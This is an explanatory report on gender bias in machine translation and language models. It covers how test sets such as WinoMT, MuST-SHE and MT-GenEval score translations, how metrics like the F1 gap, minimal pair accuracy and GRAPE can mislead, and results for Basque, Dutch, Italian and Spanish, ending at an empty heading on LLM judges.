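Suppose a text reads "Dr. Ana Ruiz works nights. The doctor finished the shift at six." A system that translates one sentence at a time cannot use the name "Ana" when it translates the second sentence, so the doctor's gender is ambiguous.

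Sometimes the source text doesn't contain the information needed to choose a gender. "I am happy" becomes "je suis heureux" in French if the speaker is a man and "je suis heureuse" if she is a woman. Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way tested whether supplying the speaker's gender would help in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (2019, first presented in 2018). They used speeches from the European Parliament, where men had spoken 67% of the sentences in the English–French data. For each of ten language pairs, they trained one system on the plain text and another on the same text with the speaker's gender tagged before each English sentence.

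The tag raised the BLEU score for French from 37.8 to 39.3. The gain was larger for women's sentences with "I" (1.3 points) than for men's (0.7 points), as one would expect if missing information had mainly harmed women. In one case, the tag changed a woman's "heureux" to "heureuse". In another, the untagged system had made the opposite mistake, using "vice-présidente" for a male vice-president.

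But the tag made no significant difference for Spanish, and it significantly improved Danish translations, even though Danish adjectives do not depend on the speaker's gender. Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggest that the tag also affected word choice, because women and men tend to phrase things differently. BLEU covers every word in a translation, so the gains in BLEU don't show how much of the gender problem the tag solved.

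### Gender lost on the way through English

Developers have far more translations between English and other languages than between, say, Italian and French. Some systems therefore translate Italian into English and then English into French. An Italian woman's "Mi sono sentita giudicata" becomes "I felt judged", which no longer shows that the speaker is a woman. French requires a masculine or feminine form here, and the system may produce the masculine "Je me suis senti jugé".

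In *Gender Lost In Translation*, Cabrera and Niehues (2023) measured this loss by translating sentences from TED talks between French and Italian through English, German or Spanish. The table shows how often the system produced the correct gendered word when speakers described themselves. Synonyms count as failures, so not every failure is a gender error.

| Intermediate language | Feminine words correct | Masculine words correct |
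|---|---|---|
| English | 19.2% | 48.7% |
| German | 18.4% | 49.8% |
| Spanish | 29.4% | 45.7% |

Spanish kept more of the feminine forms because it marks the speaker's gender in sentences like this one. German loses the same information as English, because its adjectives and participles don't change with the speaker's gender in sentences like "I felt judged". Cabrera and Niehues had expected German to help too, since it has grammatical gender. The three systems were also trained on different sets of translations, which could account for some of the differences.

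English is only one of the causes, even here. Translation through Spanish still favored men. The system trained on translations to and from English got 20.2% of the feminine words right when it translated directly between Italian and French, hardly better than when it wrote an English sentence in between.

### What changes with large language models

A large language model can translate a whole document at once, and a user can tell it that a doctor in the text is a woman. This should weaken two of the causes, lost context and translation through English. The studies below show that the preference for masculine forms persists, but they mostly use isolated sentences, so they don't measure this advantage.

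Xu and Mendes (2026), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, tested 120 sentences on two dedicated translation services, Google Translate and DeepL, and two language models, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. All four used mostly masculine forms, the translation services more so than the language models. Xu and Mendes cite an earlier study that found language models more biased than dedicated systems for Spanish and Catalan, but it used base models, which have not had instruction tuning. The two results are compatible if instruction tuning reduces the bias. It seemed to do so in a study by Manna and colleagues, where, on neutral sentences, the instruction-tuned model had the lowest masculine share of the three tested, though it is unclear which part of the training made the difference.

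Newer models also depart from employment figures. Murillo and colleagues compared translations from Basque into Spanish with the share of women in each job in the Basque Country. GPT-5 matched the figures most closely (correlation 0.49), but NLLB-200, an older open translation model, did almost as well (0.44), and Claude Sonnet 4 had a much weaker correlation (0.19). Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, but on average the systems used the masculine for this job more than 20 times as often as the men's share would predict. Nurse was the only job that several models consistently put in the feminine more often than the figures would predict, and then only slightly. Murillo and colleagues attribute the pattern to how common masculine forms are in the training data and to their role as the grammatical default.

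A model that gets better at using gender clues may not become more balanced when a sentence has none. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) argue that a good model should be confident about, for example, a protester's gender when the sentence includes "she", and evenly split between masculine and feminine when it includes "they". In their early tests, models tended to be less certain when the gender was clear than when it was ambiguous. Across the full study, models that translated more accurately were not reliably better at staying uncertain about ambiguous sentences.

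### The dispute over the masculine generic

An even split between masculine and feminine forms is the right target only if the masculine implies that the person is a man. The grammar of the Real Academia Española, the leading authority on standard Spanish, treats the masculine as the unmarked gender, which can refer to men or to people in general, while the feminine refers only to women. On this view, "los doctores" already includes women, and pairs such as "doctoras y doctores" are usually unnecessary. A system that writes the masculine for a person of unknown gender is using correct Spanish, and many human translators would do the same.

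Derner and colleagues take the opposite position. They count the generic masculine plural as bias because it makes women less visible, and they describe naming both genders as the new standard. For this they cite guidelines from UN Women, a United Nations agency that promotes equality. Because these guidelines are an institution's recommendations, they aren't evidence of what most Spanish speakers write.

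The grammatical argument is stronger for groups and general statements, such as "a patient should ask a doctor", than for sentences about one particular person, such as "The doctor finished the shift". But in some languages a masculine noun can be right even for someone known to be a woman. Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that the usual Russian word for "doctor", "vrach", is masculine, and that Russian speakers may find the feminine "vrachikha" rude.

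Systems that make doctors masculine and nurses feminine reflect stereotypes as well as a grammatical rule. A translator who applied the masculine generic consistently would write "el enfermero" for a nurse of unknown gender, just as they would write "el doctor" for a doctor.

Experiments suggest that a masculine form can make people think of men even when it grammatically includes women. In *Generically Intended, but Specifically Interpreted*, Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2008) asked people whether a sentence about a group, such as social workers, could sensibly be followed by one that mentioned some of the women or some of the men. In French and German, where the group noun was in the masculine plural, participants accepted the continuation about men more often, even for jobs associated with women. In English, where the noun had no gender, their answers followed the job's gender stereotype.

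The experiment tested quick judgments, so it does not show that readers thought the group excluded women. It also did not test Spanish or machine translations. But it used plurals, which are the forms most naturally read as including women, so a singular such as "el doctor" may suggest a man even more strongly.

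## Scoring translations when the sentence states the gender

If an English sentence calls a doctor "she", the correct Spanish translation is "la doctora", not "el doctor", so a tester can count errors rather than just masculine and feminine forms. WinoMT, the best-known test of this kind, showed in 2019 that commercial systems often ignored the pronoun, and a 2026 study found that small open language models still did. Systems seem to do better on sentences from real talks and articles. The quality of translations into Basque hardly depends on whether the text is about a woman or a man.

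### How WinoMT works

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences. Each sentence has two people identified by their roles, usually jobs, and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the pronoun refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation needs "la doctora". The nurse's gender is unknown, and the test doesn't score it.

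The test has four steps:

1. The system translates every sentence into a language with grammatical gender.
2. Alignment software, which estimates which words in the two texts correspond, finds the translation of "the doctor".
3. Another program reads the gender of that translation from its article or ending.
4. The tester compares the result with the English pronoun.

Since the pronoun shows the correct gender, the tester does not need human translations and can easily add new languages. About 1,800 sentences refer to men, the same number refer to women, and 240 use a neutral pronoun. Two subsets of 1,584 sentences each help test for stereotypes. In one, the pronoun matches the gender of most people in that job in the United States, as with a female housekeeper, and in the other it is the opposite gender.

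### Accuracy, the F1 gap and the stereotype gap

Suppose a system translates 200 sentences with these results:

| | Masculine translation | Feminine translation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sentences about men | 90 | 10 |
| 100 sentences about women | 60 | 40 |

**Accuracy** is the share of sentences with the right gender, here 130 of 200, or 65%.

**The F1 gap** compares masculine and feminine forms. F1 combines two quantities, recall and precision. Masculine recall is the share of sentences about men that come out masculine (90 of 100, or 0.90). Masculine precision is the share of masculine translations that really are about men (90 of 150, or 0.60). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall):

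- masculine F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.90) = 0.72
- feminine F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / (0.80 + 0.40) = 0.53

The F1 gap of 0.19, or 19 points, is easy to misread because the system gets 10% of the men and 60% of the women wrong, a difference of 50 points. The F1 gap is smaller because the 60 women translated as men also lower masculine precision. Testers should therefore report accuracy for women and men alongside the F1 gap.

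**The stereotype gap** is the system's F1 on sentences that match job stereotypes minus its F1 on sentences that go against them. Some later studies use accuracy instead. The target for both gaps is zero. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out that a large negative gap is as undesirable as a large positive one.

### The 2019 results

Stanovsky and colleagues tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN on up to eight languages each. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 74%. Every combination of service and language had a positive stereotype gap, and all but one had a higher F1 for masculine forms than for feminine ones. The table shows some of the more unusual results.

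| Service and language | Accuracy | F1 gap (masculine minus feminine) | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Google, French | 63.6% | 6.4 points | 26.7 points |
| Microsoft, German | 74.1% | 0.0 points | 30.2 points |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0% | 49.4 points | 5.3 points |

Microsoft's German translations had no F1 gap, but they were much less accurate for people whose jobs go against gender stereotypes. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations had a small stereotype gap, probably because they used masculine forms for almost everyone. A system that used masculine forms for everyone would have no stereotype gap, since it would be right about every man and wrong about every woman, whatever their jobs. A tester who reported only one of the two gaps could make either service look fair.

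The researchers also added "pretty" before each woman's job and "handsome" before each man's. Google's accuracy rose from 53% to 64% in Spanish and from 38% to 49% in Russian. The service could therefore produce many of the feminine forms it had missed when the sentence gave a stronger clue than a pronoun elsewhere in it. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the services have changed a great deal since 2019.

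### When a right answer is only the default

In the invented example, the system was 90% accurate for men but also used the masculine for 60% of the women, so changing "she" to "he" raised the masculine share by only 30 points. High accuracy for men doesn't show that a system uses the pronoun, because a system that always used the masculine would score 100% for men.

In 2025, Manna and colleagues proposed a stricter measure called minimal pair accuracy. It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". The system gets credit for a pair only if it writes the Italian "la bibliotecaria" for the first sentence and "il bibliotecario" for the second. If it ignores the pronoun and writes the same job title both times, it gets no credit. If the 200 invented sentences were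 100 such pairs, the system would get between 30 and 40 pairs right.

In 2026, Manna and colleagues applied this measure to Llama 2 and two models built from it. TowerBase had further multilingual training, and TowerInstruct had that training plus instruction tuning. The table also includes mBART, an older translation model from the 2025 study.

| Model | Correct for men | Correct for women | Both versions correct |
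|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% |

Llama 2 chose the correct gender for about four men in five, but it adapted to the pronoun in only about one pair in eight. Most of its success with men therefore came from its tendency to use the masculine. Instruction tuning nearly tripled the share of correct pairs, but accuracy for men fell by about 8 points from Llama 2 to TowerInstruct. Some of that loss is expected when a model uses the masculine less automatically, although a model that had fully learned to use the pronoun would have improved for women without getting worse for men. The older mBART did slightly better on pairs and much better on men, so newer language models of this size have no clear advantage on this task.

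Splitting the results by job separates the preference for the masculine from the effect of stereotypes:

| Job mostly held by | Pronoun | Llama 2 correct | TowerInstruct correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | he | 90.2% | 86.5% |
| Men | she | 9.9% | 40.9% |
| Women | he | 70.2% | 58.4% |
| Women | she | 39.5% | 65.4% |

Llama 2 was right far more often about men than women, even in jobs mostly held by women. TowerInstruct was right more often about women in those jobs and about men in jobs mostly held by men. Its remaining errors therefore come more from stereotypes than Llama 2's do. The overall scores for women and men do not show this difference.

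Luck can still raise minimal pair accuracy. A system that samples its output at random may happen to write the correct gender in both versions without using the pronoun. If it chose each gender half the time, it would get a quarter of the pairs right. Testers can turn sampling off. They can also count the pairs with both genders reversed, because luck alone would produce as many of those as correct pairs.

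### Newer models on a spoken version

Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) used a spoken version of WinoMT in *Hearing to Translate*, a comparison of 22 speech translation systems. The clue to gender is still the pronoun, not the speaker's voice. They calculate the gap by dividing the difference in F1 by the masculine F1, so the invented system above would have a gap of 26% instead of 19 points. Their figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019.

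Most of the systems transcribed the speech with one model and translated the transcript with another. In these systems, the gap depended almost entirely on the translation model. Across four speech recognizers, it was 25% to 27% for Gemma 3, 18% to 19% for Aya Expanse and −3% to −4% for Tower+, a model specialized in translation. The negative gap means that Tower+ did slightly better on feminine forms. Among the models that process speech directly, the gap was 12% for Qwen3-Omni and 66% for Phi-4-Multimodal.

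These results show that a large gap is avoidable, but a small gap does not imply good translations. A system that got the gender wrong for half of the women and half of the men would have no gap. Papi and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and Manna and colleagues' models had 7 billion. Neither study tested the flagship models of 2026, so these scores don't show how well those models match the gender of a pronoun.

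### Sentences from talks and articles

WinoMT's sentences follow templates, and some are hard to interpret. In one, "she" could grammatically be either the analyst or the librarian, and readers need common sense to tell that she is the librarian. An error on such a sentence may mean that the system misunderstood who "she" was, not that it ignored her gender. Even people agree only about 95% of the time on who the pronouns in these sentences refer to.

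*Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) instead uses sentences from TED talks. Its test set, MuST-SHE, has about 1,000 excerpts each for Italian and French. In roughly half, the words reveal the person's gender, as when a speaker mentions "these older women". In the others, speakers talk about themselves ("I was born and brought up in Mumbai"), and the only clue to their gender is their voice.

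Each excerpt comes with a correct translation and a copy that differs only in the gendered words, such as "nata" and "nato" for "born". The tester counts how many of the gendered words in each version also appear in the system's output. For one system that transcribed speech and then translated the text into Italian, the results were:

| Excerpts | Correct feminine words produced | Masculine produced instead | Correct masculine words produced | Feminine produced instead |
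|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words reveal the gender | 48.9% | 15.7% | 51.2% | 10.8% |
| All | 33.7% | 24.5% | 47.6% | 11.2% |

The percentages for each gender do not add up to 100 because the system often used a different word. Excluding those cases, the system chose the right gender in Italian for 76% of feminine words and 83% of masculine ones when the text revealed the gender, a gap of 7 points. In French, the gap was about 1 point. Across all the Italian excerpts, the gap was 23 points, mainly because the transcripts of women talking about themselves did not reveal their gender. A tester who wants to know whether a system follows clues in the text should therefore exclude excerpts that lack those clues.

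*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) also counts only cases in which the system produced one of the two forms. On MuST-SHE, one speech translation system got 77% to 81% of feminine words and 91% to 94% of masculine words right, depending on the language. Another got 39% to 50% of feminine words and 73% to 77% of masculine words right. Without a separate figure for excerpts whose words reveal the gender, it is unclear how many of these errors the system could have avoided by using the text alone.

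The hand-marked sentences in *ConGA* also come from MuST-SHE. When the English text showed that a person was a woman and the Italian translation marked that person's gender, TowerInstruct was right 104 times and wrong 8 times. For men, it was right 173 times and never wrong. mBART was right 88 times and wrong 25 times for women, and right 165 times and wrong 2 times for men.

The errors again mostly turned women into men, but they were much less common than on WinoMT. TowerInstruct gave the correct gender for 93% of these women and mBART for 78%, compared with 52% and 47% on WinoMT. The figures are not fully comparable, because WinoMT counts a translation as wrong if the software cannot find a gender, while these percentages exclude people whose gender does not show in the Italian. Still, the large difference suggests that WinoMT overstates how often these models get women's gender wrong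 in ordinary text.

*ConGA* also reports a recall of 35% for women with TowerInstruct, but most of the missing 65% are not gender errors. The denominator includes every English word marked as referring to a woman, even pronouns such as "she" that Italian normally leaves out.

### Pairs from Wikipedia

To build the *MT-GenEval* test set, Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022) took English sentences from Wikipedia, wrote a version of each with the gender changed, and had professionals translate both versions into eight languages. The test set has 300 pairs per language. A system gets credit only if it gets both versions of a sentence right, a rule that Manna and colleagues later used too.

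To score an output, a program lists the words that appear only in the translation with the wrong gender. If the librarian is a man, for example, the correct Spanish translation has "bibliotecario" and "atropellado" (run over), and the wrong one has "bibliotecaria" and "atropellada". The program marks the output as wrong if it contains either feminine word.

This method is simple but lenient. A system that used a feminine synonym missing from the human translations would pass, and so would one that produced no output. Currey and colleagues acknowledge the problem with synonyms. They could not check the method on the swapped pairs because the people judging those translations disagreed too often. On these pairs, their basic research systems scored 63% for French, 71% for German and 80% for Russian. These are much higher than the minimal pair accuracies on WinoMT, but the lenient scoring could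 explain some of the difference.

In a second part of the test, the clue is in an earlier sentence. For example, "she continued her career" at a factory appears in one sentence, and the next refers to her as "the chief brigadier". Professional translators judged the output of three commercial systems, which got the gender right in 51% to 61% of cases, depending on the system and language. Half of the people in this part are women, so a system that always used the masculine would score 50%. Human translations scored 91% to 98%, so the task is feasible.

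### Whether the rest of the translation is worse

A system could get a woman's gender right and still translate the text about her less well. Currey and colleagues checked for this by comparing BLEU scores for the masculine and feminine versions of the same sentences. The masculine versions scored 9.6 points higher on average across the eight languages. The difference was about 13 points for German but less than half a point for Arabic.

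An incorrect "el doctor" also lowers BLEU, so much of the difference could come from gender errors that the accuracy score already counts. A German speaker checked some of the sentences with the most extreme differences and found that most also differed in parts unrelated to gender. In one example from a research system, "I wanted my mother back" became a statement about taking care of her, while the version about a father stayed closer to the original. Because these sentences were chosen for their extreme differences, they do not show how common such errors are.

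Translation into Basque offers a cleaner test, because the output has few gendered words to get wrong. Murillo and colleagues built a test called FLORES+Gender from news articles, children's texts and travel guides. They wrote a masculine and a feminine version of 363 Spanish sentences and 155 English ones, changing names where needed. They had fifteen systems translate the sentences into Basque, then compared the output with human reference translations using two measures, one based on shared character sequences and the other on the number of edits needed to match the reference.

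Gender had a weak effect on translation scores. Of 60 comparisons between masculine and feminine versions, five were statistically significant; about three would be expected by chance. Three of the five favored the masculine version and two the feminine. Batua, a Basque translation service, scored higher on masculine sentences from Spanish on both measures, but by less than one point. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about one point higher on feminine sentences from English on one measure, and GPT-5 showed no significant differences.

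When translating from Spanish, 11 of the 15 systems had slightly higher character scores for the masculine versions, but when translating from English, 13 had slightly higher scores for the feminine versions. These patterns are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the systems translated the same sentences. If one set of references happened to use more predictable wording, most systems would score higher on it.

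The dataset is small and automatic scores can miss subtle errors, so there could still be a modest difference in quality. The contrast with the large BLEU differences in *MT-GenEval* fits the idea that those came mostly from gendered words, but the Basque study's newer systems and different target language could also explain it.

### Where the scoring goes wrong

WinoMT's automatic steps introduce errors. To measure them, Stanovsky and colleagues asked native speakers to identify the gender in 100 translations for each system and language. The software's labels agreed with theirs 87% of the time on average, while the native speakers agreed with each other 90% of the time. The software may match "the doctor" with the word for the nurse, or fail to identify a word's gender. In French and Italian, for example, the article "l'" can be masculine or feminine, and without vowel marks, the Hebrew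 words for a male and a female baker look identical.

Such failures count as translation errors. The software found no gender in 9.4% of Llama 2's translations and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's. A pair fails if either version is unreadable, so at TowerInstruct's rate, up to a quarter of pairs could fail for this reason alone. Manna and colleagues found that counting every unreadable case as correct would not change their main conclusions, but a tester comparing two similar systems should read a sample by hand.

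Grammar can also make the expected answer wrong. The Spanish "sastre" (tailor) and the French "soldat" (soldier) have no separate feminine form in the test, so a good translation of a sentence about a woman may look masculine. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) reports that the software labels some masculine Russian forms as neutral because Russian speakers use them for both women and men. A correct translation about a man could then count as an error.

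A translation into Hindi can also lose a person's gender without getting it wrong. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (Savi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "She completed the project". In the natural Hindi translation, the verb agrees with the word for "project", which is masculine, and nothing shows that the subject is a woman. On 15,750 sentences that state a gender, the scoring software found the right gender in 11% of GPT-4o-mini's translations. Most of the model's translations used this construction, so the other 89% did not all give the wrong gender.

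Whether such a translation is an error depends on the purpose of the test. Savi and colleagues treat it as a failure because the English writer chose to state the gender. *MT-GenEval* would accept the same translation because it contains no word of the wrong gender. The benchmark's own translators had instructions not to add gender where that would sound unnatural. For a story in which the woman's identity matters, Savi and colleagues' standard makes more sense. For a test of male defaults, neutral translations should be a separate category because they do not present the woman as a man.

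WinoMT also depends on features of English. When Murillo and colleagues translated it into Basque, the difference between "he" and "she" disappeared and many sentences became duplicates, leaving 1,827 of the original 3,888. They also had to correct ungrammatical, illogical and unnatural sentences, and replace details such as currencies and emergency numbers. The stereotypes come from US employment figures, so a job labelled stereotypically male in the test may not be stereotypically male in the country where people use the translation.

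All these tests treat gender as masculine or feminine, and Manna and colleagues note that no widely used method includes non-binary people. This lowers their overall accuracy figures. Llama 2's 48.9% matches a calculation that counts all 240 sentences with a neutral pronoun as errors; without those sentences, it would be about 52%. If they count as errors, even a system that was right about every woman and every man would score only 94%.

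## Scoring translations when the gender is not stated

When a sentence does not state a person's gender, a masculine and a feminine translation can both be correct, so a tester can't count errors. Instead, the tester can compare a system's choices over many such sentences with a standard, but the result depends heavily on which standard the tester picks. Most of the systems in the studies below used far more masculine forms than feminine ones, even for jobs that women mostly do. The main exceptions are translation into Dutch, where most job titles apply to people of any gender, and a few systems that used more feminine forms on some sentences.

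### Choosing a standard

Suppose a system translates 100 ambiguous sentences, each about a job in which 70% of the workers are men. It produces 85 masculine translations, 10 feminine ones and 5 neutral ones.

| Standard | Target | Verdict on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | As many feminine forms as masculine | 75 more masculine forms than feminine |
| Real shares, in proportion | 70% masculine | Too many masculine forms |
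| Real shares, majority gender for each job | 100% masculine | 10 feminine forms too many |
| Neutral wording | 100% neutral | 5 successes and 95 failures |
| Both forms | A masculine and a feminine version every time | No successes |

The case for **equal shares** is that the sentence gives no reason to prefer either gender. This standard needs no employment data and does not carry existing inequalities into the translation. Farkas and Németh reject it because most jobs are not evenly split, so an uneven result may only reflect society. They define bias as exaggerating the existing division of jobs between men and women. Their ideal translator writes "she" for a job in which most workers are women and "he" for one in which most are men.

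A translator that follows the real share of women in each job is right more often than one that splits the genders evenly. If the 100 sentences describe 70 men and 30 women, always using the masculine is right for 70 people, using it at random 70% of the time is right for about 58, and an even split is right for about 50. But always using the masculine is wrong for all 30 women, while the random 70:30 rule is right for about 9 of them and the even split for about 15.

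This standard also requires choosing a country. For translation from Hungarian into English, Farkas and Németh used both Hungarian and US employment figures, because a system's training text could come from either society. Their survey of how Hungarians see jobs can help explain a system's choices, but it makes a poor target because a system that matched it would reproduce people's stereotypes.

**Neutral wording** keeps the gender unstated, as in the source. "I'm fit" can become "estoy en forma" in Spanish, which suits a speaker of any gender. Other sentences need awkward rewriting to stay neutral, so a tester who insists on neutral wording may penalize a system for translating naturally.

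Offering **both forms** leaves the choice to someone who may know the person's gender. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* argues that a well-designed model should ask for clarification or produce several translations when it cannot resolve an ambiguity. Producing several translations is easy for one sentence but harder for a document, since ten people of unknown gender allow 1,024 combinations of masculine and feminine forms. Offering only a masculine and a feminine version also leaves out non-binary people.

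A tester who accepts the masculine generic would not count any of the 85 masculine translations as a fault.

### Which translations to count

In the example, the masculine share is 85% of all translations but 89% (85 of 95) of those that show a gender. The difference grows when a system produces more neutral or unreadable output. In the 2018 test of Google Translate by Prates and colleagues, the masculine share was 58.9% of all translations but 83% of those with a masculine or feminine pronoun.

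Manna and colleagues exclude translations without a detectable gender when they calculate prior bias. Their results for Italian, on WinoMT sentences with "they" in place of "he" or "she", were:

| Model | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| TowerBase (further multilingual training) | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| TowerInstruct (also instruction-tuned) | 75.2% | 24.8% |

The masculine share fell by about 10 percentage points after instruction tuning but barely changed after the earlier multilingual training. The models may have produced some neutral translations, which this measure ignores. If the software found no gender in the same share of translations here as it did for the original WinoMT sentences, about 77% of all Llama 2 translations and 66% of all TowerInstruct translations would be masculine.

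*ConGA* also counts only gendered forms, but its sentences come from real talks and a linguist marked them by hand. When the English did not reveal a person's gender, TowerInstruct used the masculine for 215 people (86%) and the feminine for 35. The older model mBART used the masculine for 221 (88%) and the feminine for 29.

These figures leave out the many cases in which the Italian showed no gender. The linguist marked 909 English words as ambiguous, including pronouns such as "I" and "you", which Italian often drops. Several marked words can refer to one person, so the 250 gendered results should not be divided by 909 to get a rate. Still, much of the ambiguity could clearly be translated without choosing a gender.

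*ConGA* counts the masculine generic as bias, although many Italian writers would use it for a mixed group. In one sentence, "they" were "completely convinced" of a suspect's guilt, and both models wrote the masculine plural "convinti". Separate counts for individuals and groups would show how much of the imbalance depends on this scoring decision.

### Greek, German, Spanish and the Dutch exception

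Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, counted every translation, including neutral and faulty ones. They wrote short English sentences for 30 jobs, such as "The assistant finished the work", and versions with adjectives, such as "The clever assistant finished the work". Ten of the jobs were held mostly by women, ten were held mostly by men, and ten had a more even split. In early 2025, they had DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and the smaller EuroLLM translate the sentences, and they labeled each result as masculine, feminine, neutral or an error.

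On average across the four systems, 73.5% of the Spanish translations were masculine, 72% of the Greek and 67% of the German. Another 17% of the German translations were feminine, so excluding neutral results and errors would raise the German masculine share to about 80%. EuroLLM had the lowest masculine share, partly because it made the most errors, so calculating the share over all translations can make a less accurate system look less biased.

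Who does each job only partly explains the masculine forms, because in these three languages between 87% and 93% of translations were masculine both for evenly split jobs and for jobs held mostly by men. Only the jobs held mostly by women produced much variation. For these, adjectives such as "pleasant" and "shy" made a masculine translation less likely. "Stable" also seemed to do so, but mainly because systems often translated it as a building for horses, which counted as an error.

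In Dutch, by contrast, 60% to 75% of the translations were neutral, depending on the system. Most Dutch job titles have no separate feminine form, and some feminine forms mean something else. "Boerin", for example, often means a farmer's wife rather than a woman who farms. Hackenbuchner and colleagues therefore labeled a title as neutral if the main Dutch dictionary lists it as suitable for anyone.

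The exception comes from the Dutch language, not from better performance by the systems. When the researchers changed "the work" to "their work", the systems had to translate a pronoun and often wrote "zijn werk" (his work). On these 30 sentences, 70% of DeepL's Dutch translations were masculine, as were 73% of Google Translate's and 63% of EuroLLM's. Only 23% of GPT-4o's were masculine, and 70% were neutral. Testing only sentences without pronouns would have missed the male default in the other three systems.

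### Comparing Basque translations with the workforce

Murillo and colleagues used WinoMTeus, their Basque version of WinoMT, to compare the gender of translated job titles with real employment shares, taken from the Basque public employment service's July 2025 figures. Fifteen systems translated the sentences into Spanish, and fourteen also translated them into French. Claude Sonnet 4 then extracted each job title and its article, and the researchers read the gender from the article or the word's ending. The extraction was 95.5% accurate in a hand-checked sample of 100 sentences.

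They first calculated the correlation between the share of feminine translations for each job and the share of its workers who are women. GPT-5 and the older model NLLB-200 had the highest correlations in both Spanish and French, with 0.42 and 0.43 in French. Claude Sonnet 4's French correlation of 0.17 was not statistically significant. Training on Basque seemed to raise the correlation. The large version of Latxa, a Basque adaptation of Llama 3.1, had a correlation of 0.41 for Spanish, compared with 0.22 for the original Llama model of the same size.

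A high correlation between the share of women in a job and the share of feminine translations does not rule out a male default. Suppose women hold 10%, 50% and 90% of three jobs, and a system uses the feminine in 0%, 5% and 10% of its translations for them. The correlation is 1 because the feminine share rises linearly with the share of women, yet the system uses the masculine in at least 90% of its translations for every job.

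The researchers therefore also used a measure called GRAPE, which compares the two shares directly:

GRAPE for masculine forms = (masculine share of translations ÷ men's share of the job) − 1

A score of 0 means the share of masculine translations matches the share of men in the job, and 1 means it is twice as high. The table lists the five jobs done mainly by women that had the highest average scores in Spanish. The last column gives the share of masculine translations, calculated from the score. The French scores were similar.

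| Job | Men's share of the job | Average score | Implied masculine share of translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 3.5% | 23.4 | 85% |
| Tailor | 7.3% | 12.4 | 98% |
| Receptionist | 10.7% | 7.7 | 93% |
| Cashier | 13.2% | 6.9 | 104% |
| Hairdresser | 13.8% | 5.9 | 95% |

All the systems favored masculine forms overall, but the scores are a poor guide to which job has the most masculine translations. Housekeepers have by far the highest score but the lowest implied share, because so few of them are men. (The impossible 104% for cashiers suggests that the published scores are approximate.)

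The measure also makes excess feminine forms look small in jobs that women dominate. Nurses had a feminine score of 0.18 in Spanish, which Murillo and colleagues describe as very weak. But if women held 85% of nursing jobs, a system that translated every nurse as feminine would still score 0.18. Reporting the percentage of feminine translations next to the percentage of women in the job avoids this problem.

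### Whether systems respond to a need for neutral wording

A system may produce a neutral translation because the source text doesn't reveal the person's gender, or because the target language has many neutral words. To distinguish these causes, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, used short dialogues in which characters describe themselves or each other with adjectives. They changed only whether the text revealed the described person's gender. For example, "She laughed back, 'No, I'm professional'" became "I laughed back, 'No, I'm professional'".

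They tested 21 systems from a 2024 translation competition, though not every system covered all three target languages: Icelandic, Czech and Spanish. A program looked up the gender of each translated adjective. It counted five kinds of neutral output:

- an adjective with the same form for women and men, such as the Spanish "fuerte" (strong)
- a neuter form, which exists in Icelandic and Czech but does not usually apply to people
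- a different construction, such as "en forma"
- the English adjective left untranslated
- a form that combines endings, such as "musculos(o/a)"

The measure of interest is the neutral share when the gender is unknown minus the neutral share when it is known. GPT-4's Spanish translations show why the subtraction matters:

| Gender of the person described | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
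| Stated | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| Not stated | 56% | 6% | 37% |

More than a third of the translations were neutral, but the share was no higher when the gender was unknown. GPT-4 used neutral adjectives when they happened to fit and otherwise switched mostly to the masculine. No system's share of neutral translations changed by more than about 3 points when the text used "I" or "you", which left the gender unstated.

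In another set of sentences, Dawkins and colleagues used "they" for one person, which is a more deliberate sign that the gender is open. Only five of the 46 combinations of system and language showed a clear increase in neutral forms. The largest was for Claude 3.5 in Icelandic, where the neutral share rose from 22% to 40%, mainly through combined endings. Combined endings offer only a masculine and a feminine option, so a tester could reasonably put them in a separate category for translations that give both forms.

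With "I" and "you", eight of the 46 combinations produced more feminine than masculine forms, including GPT-4 in Icelandic (49% to 34%). One Czech system, CUNI-MH, used the feminine for 76% of adjectives and the masculine for 5% in the simplest sentences, such as "'I think I'm smart', I said." But with "they", all 46 combinations favored the masculine, so testing one type of ambiguous sentence is not enough to establish a system's default.

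Stereotypes changed the balance between masculine and feminine forms but hardly affected the share of neutral ones. Claude 3.5 used feminine adjectives in 6% of its Czech translations when the speaker's manner was described with a stereotypically masculine adverb, such as "debonairly", and in 35% when the adverb was stereotypically feminine, such as "demurely". The neutral share was 16% in one case and 17% in the other.

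### Using a language model as judge

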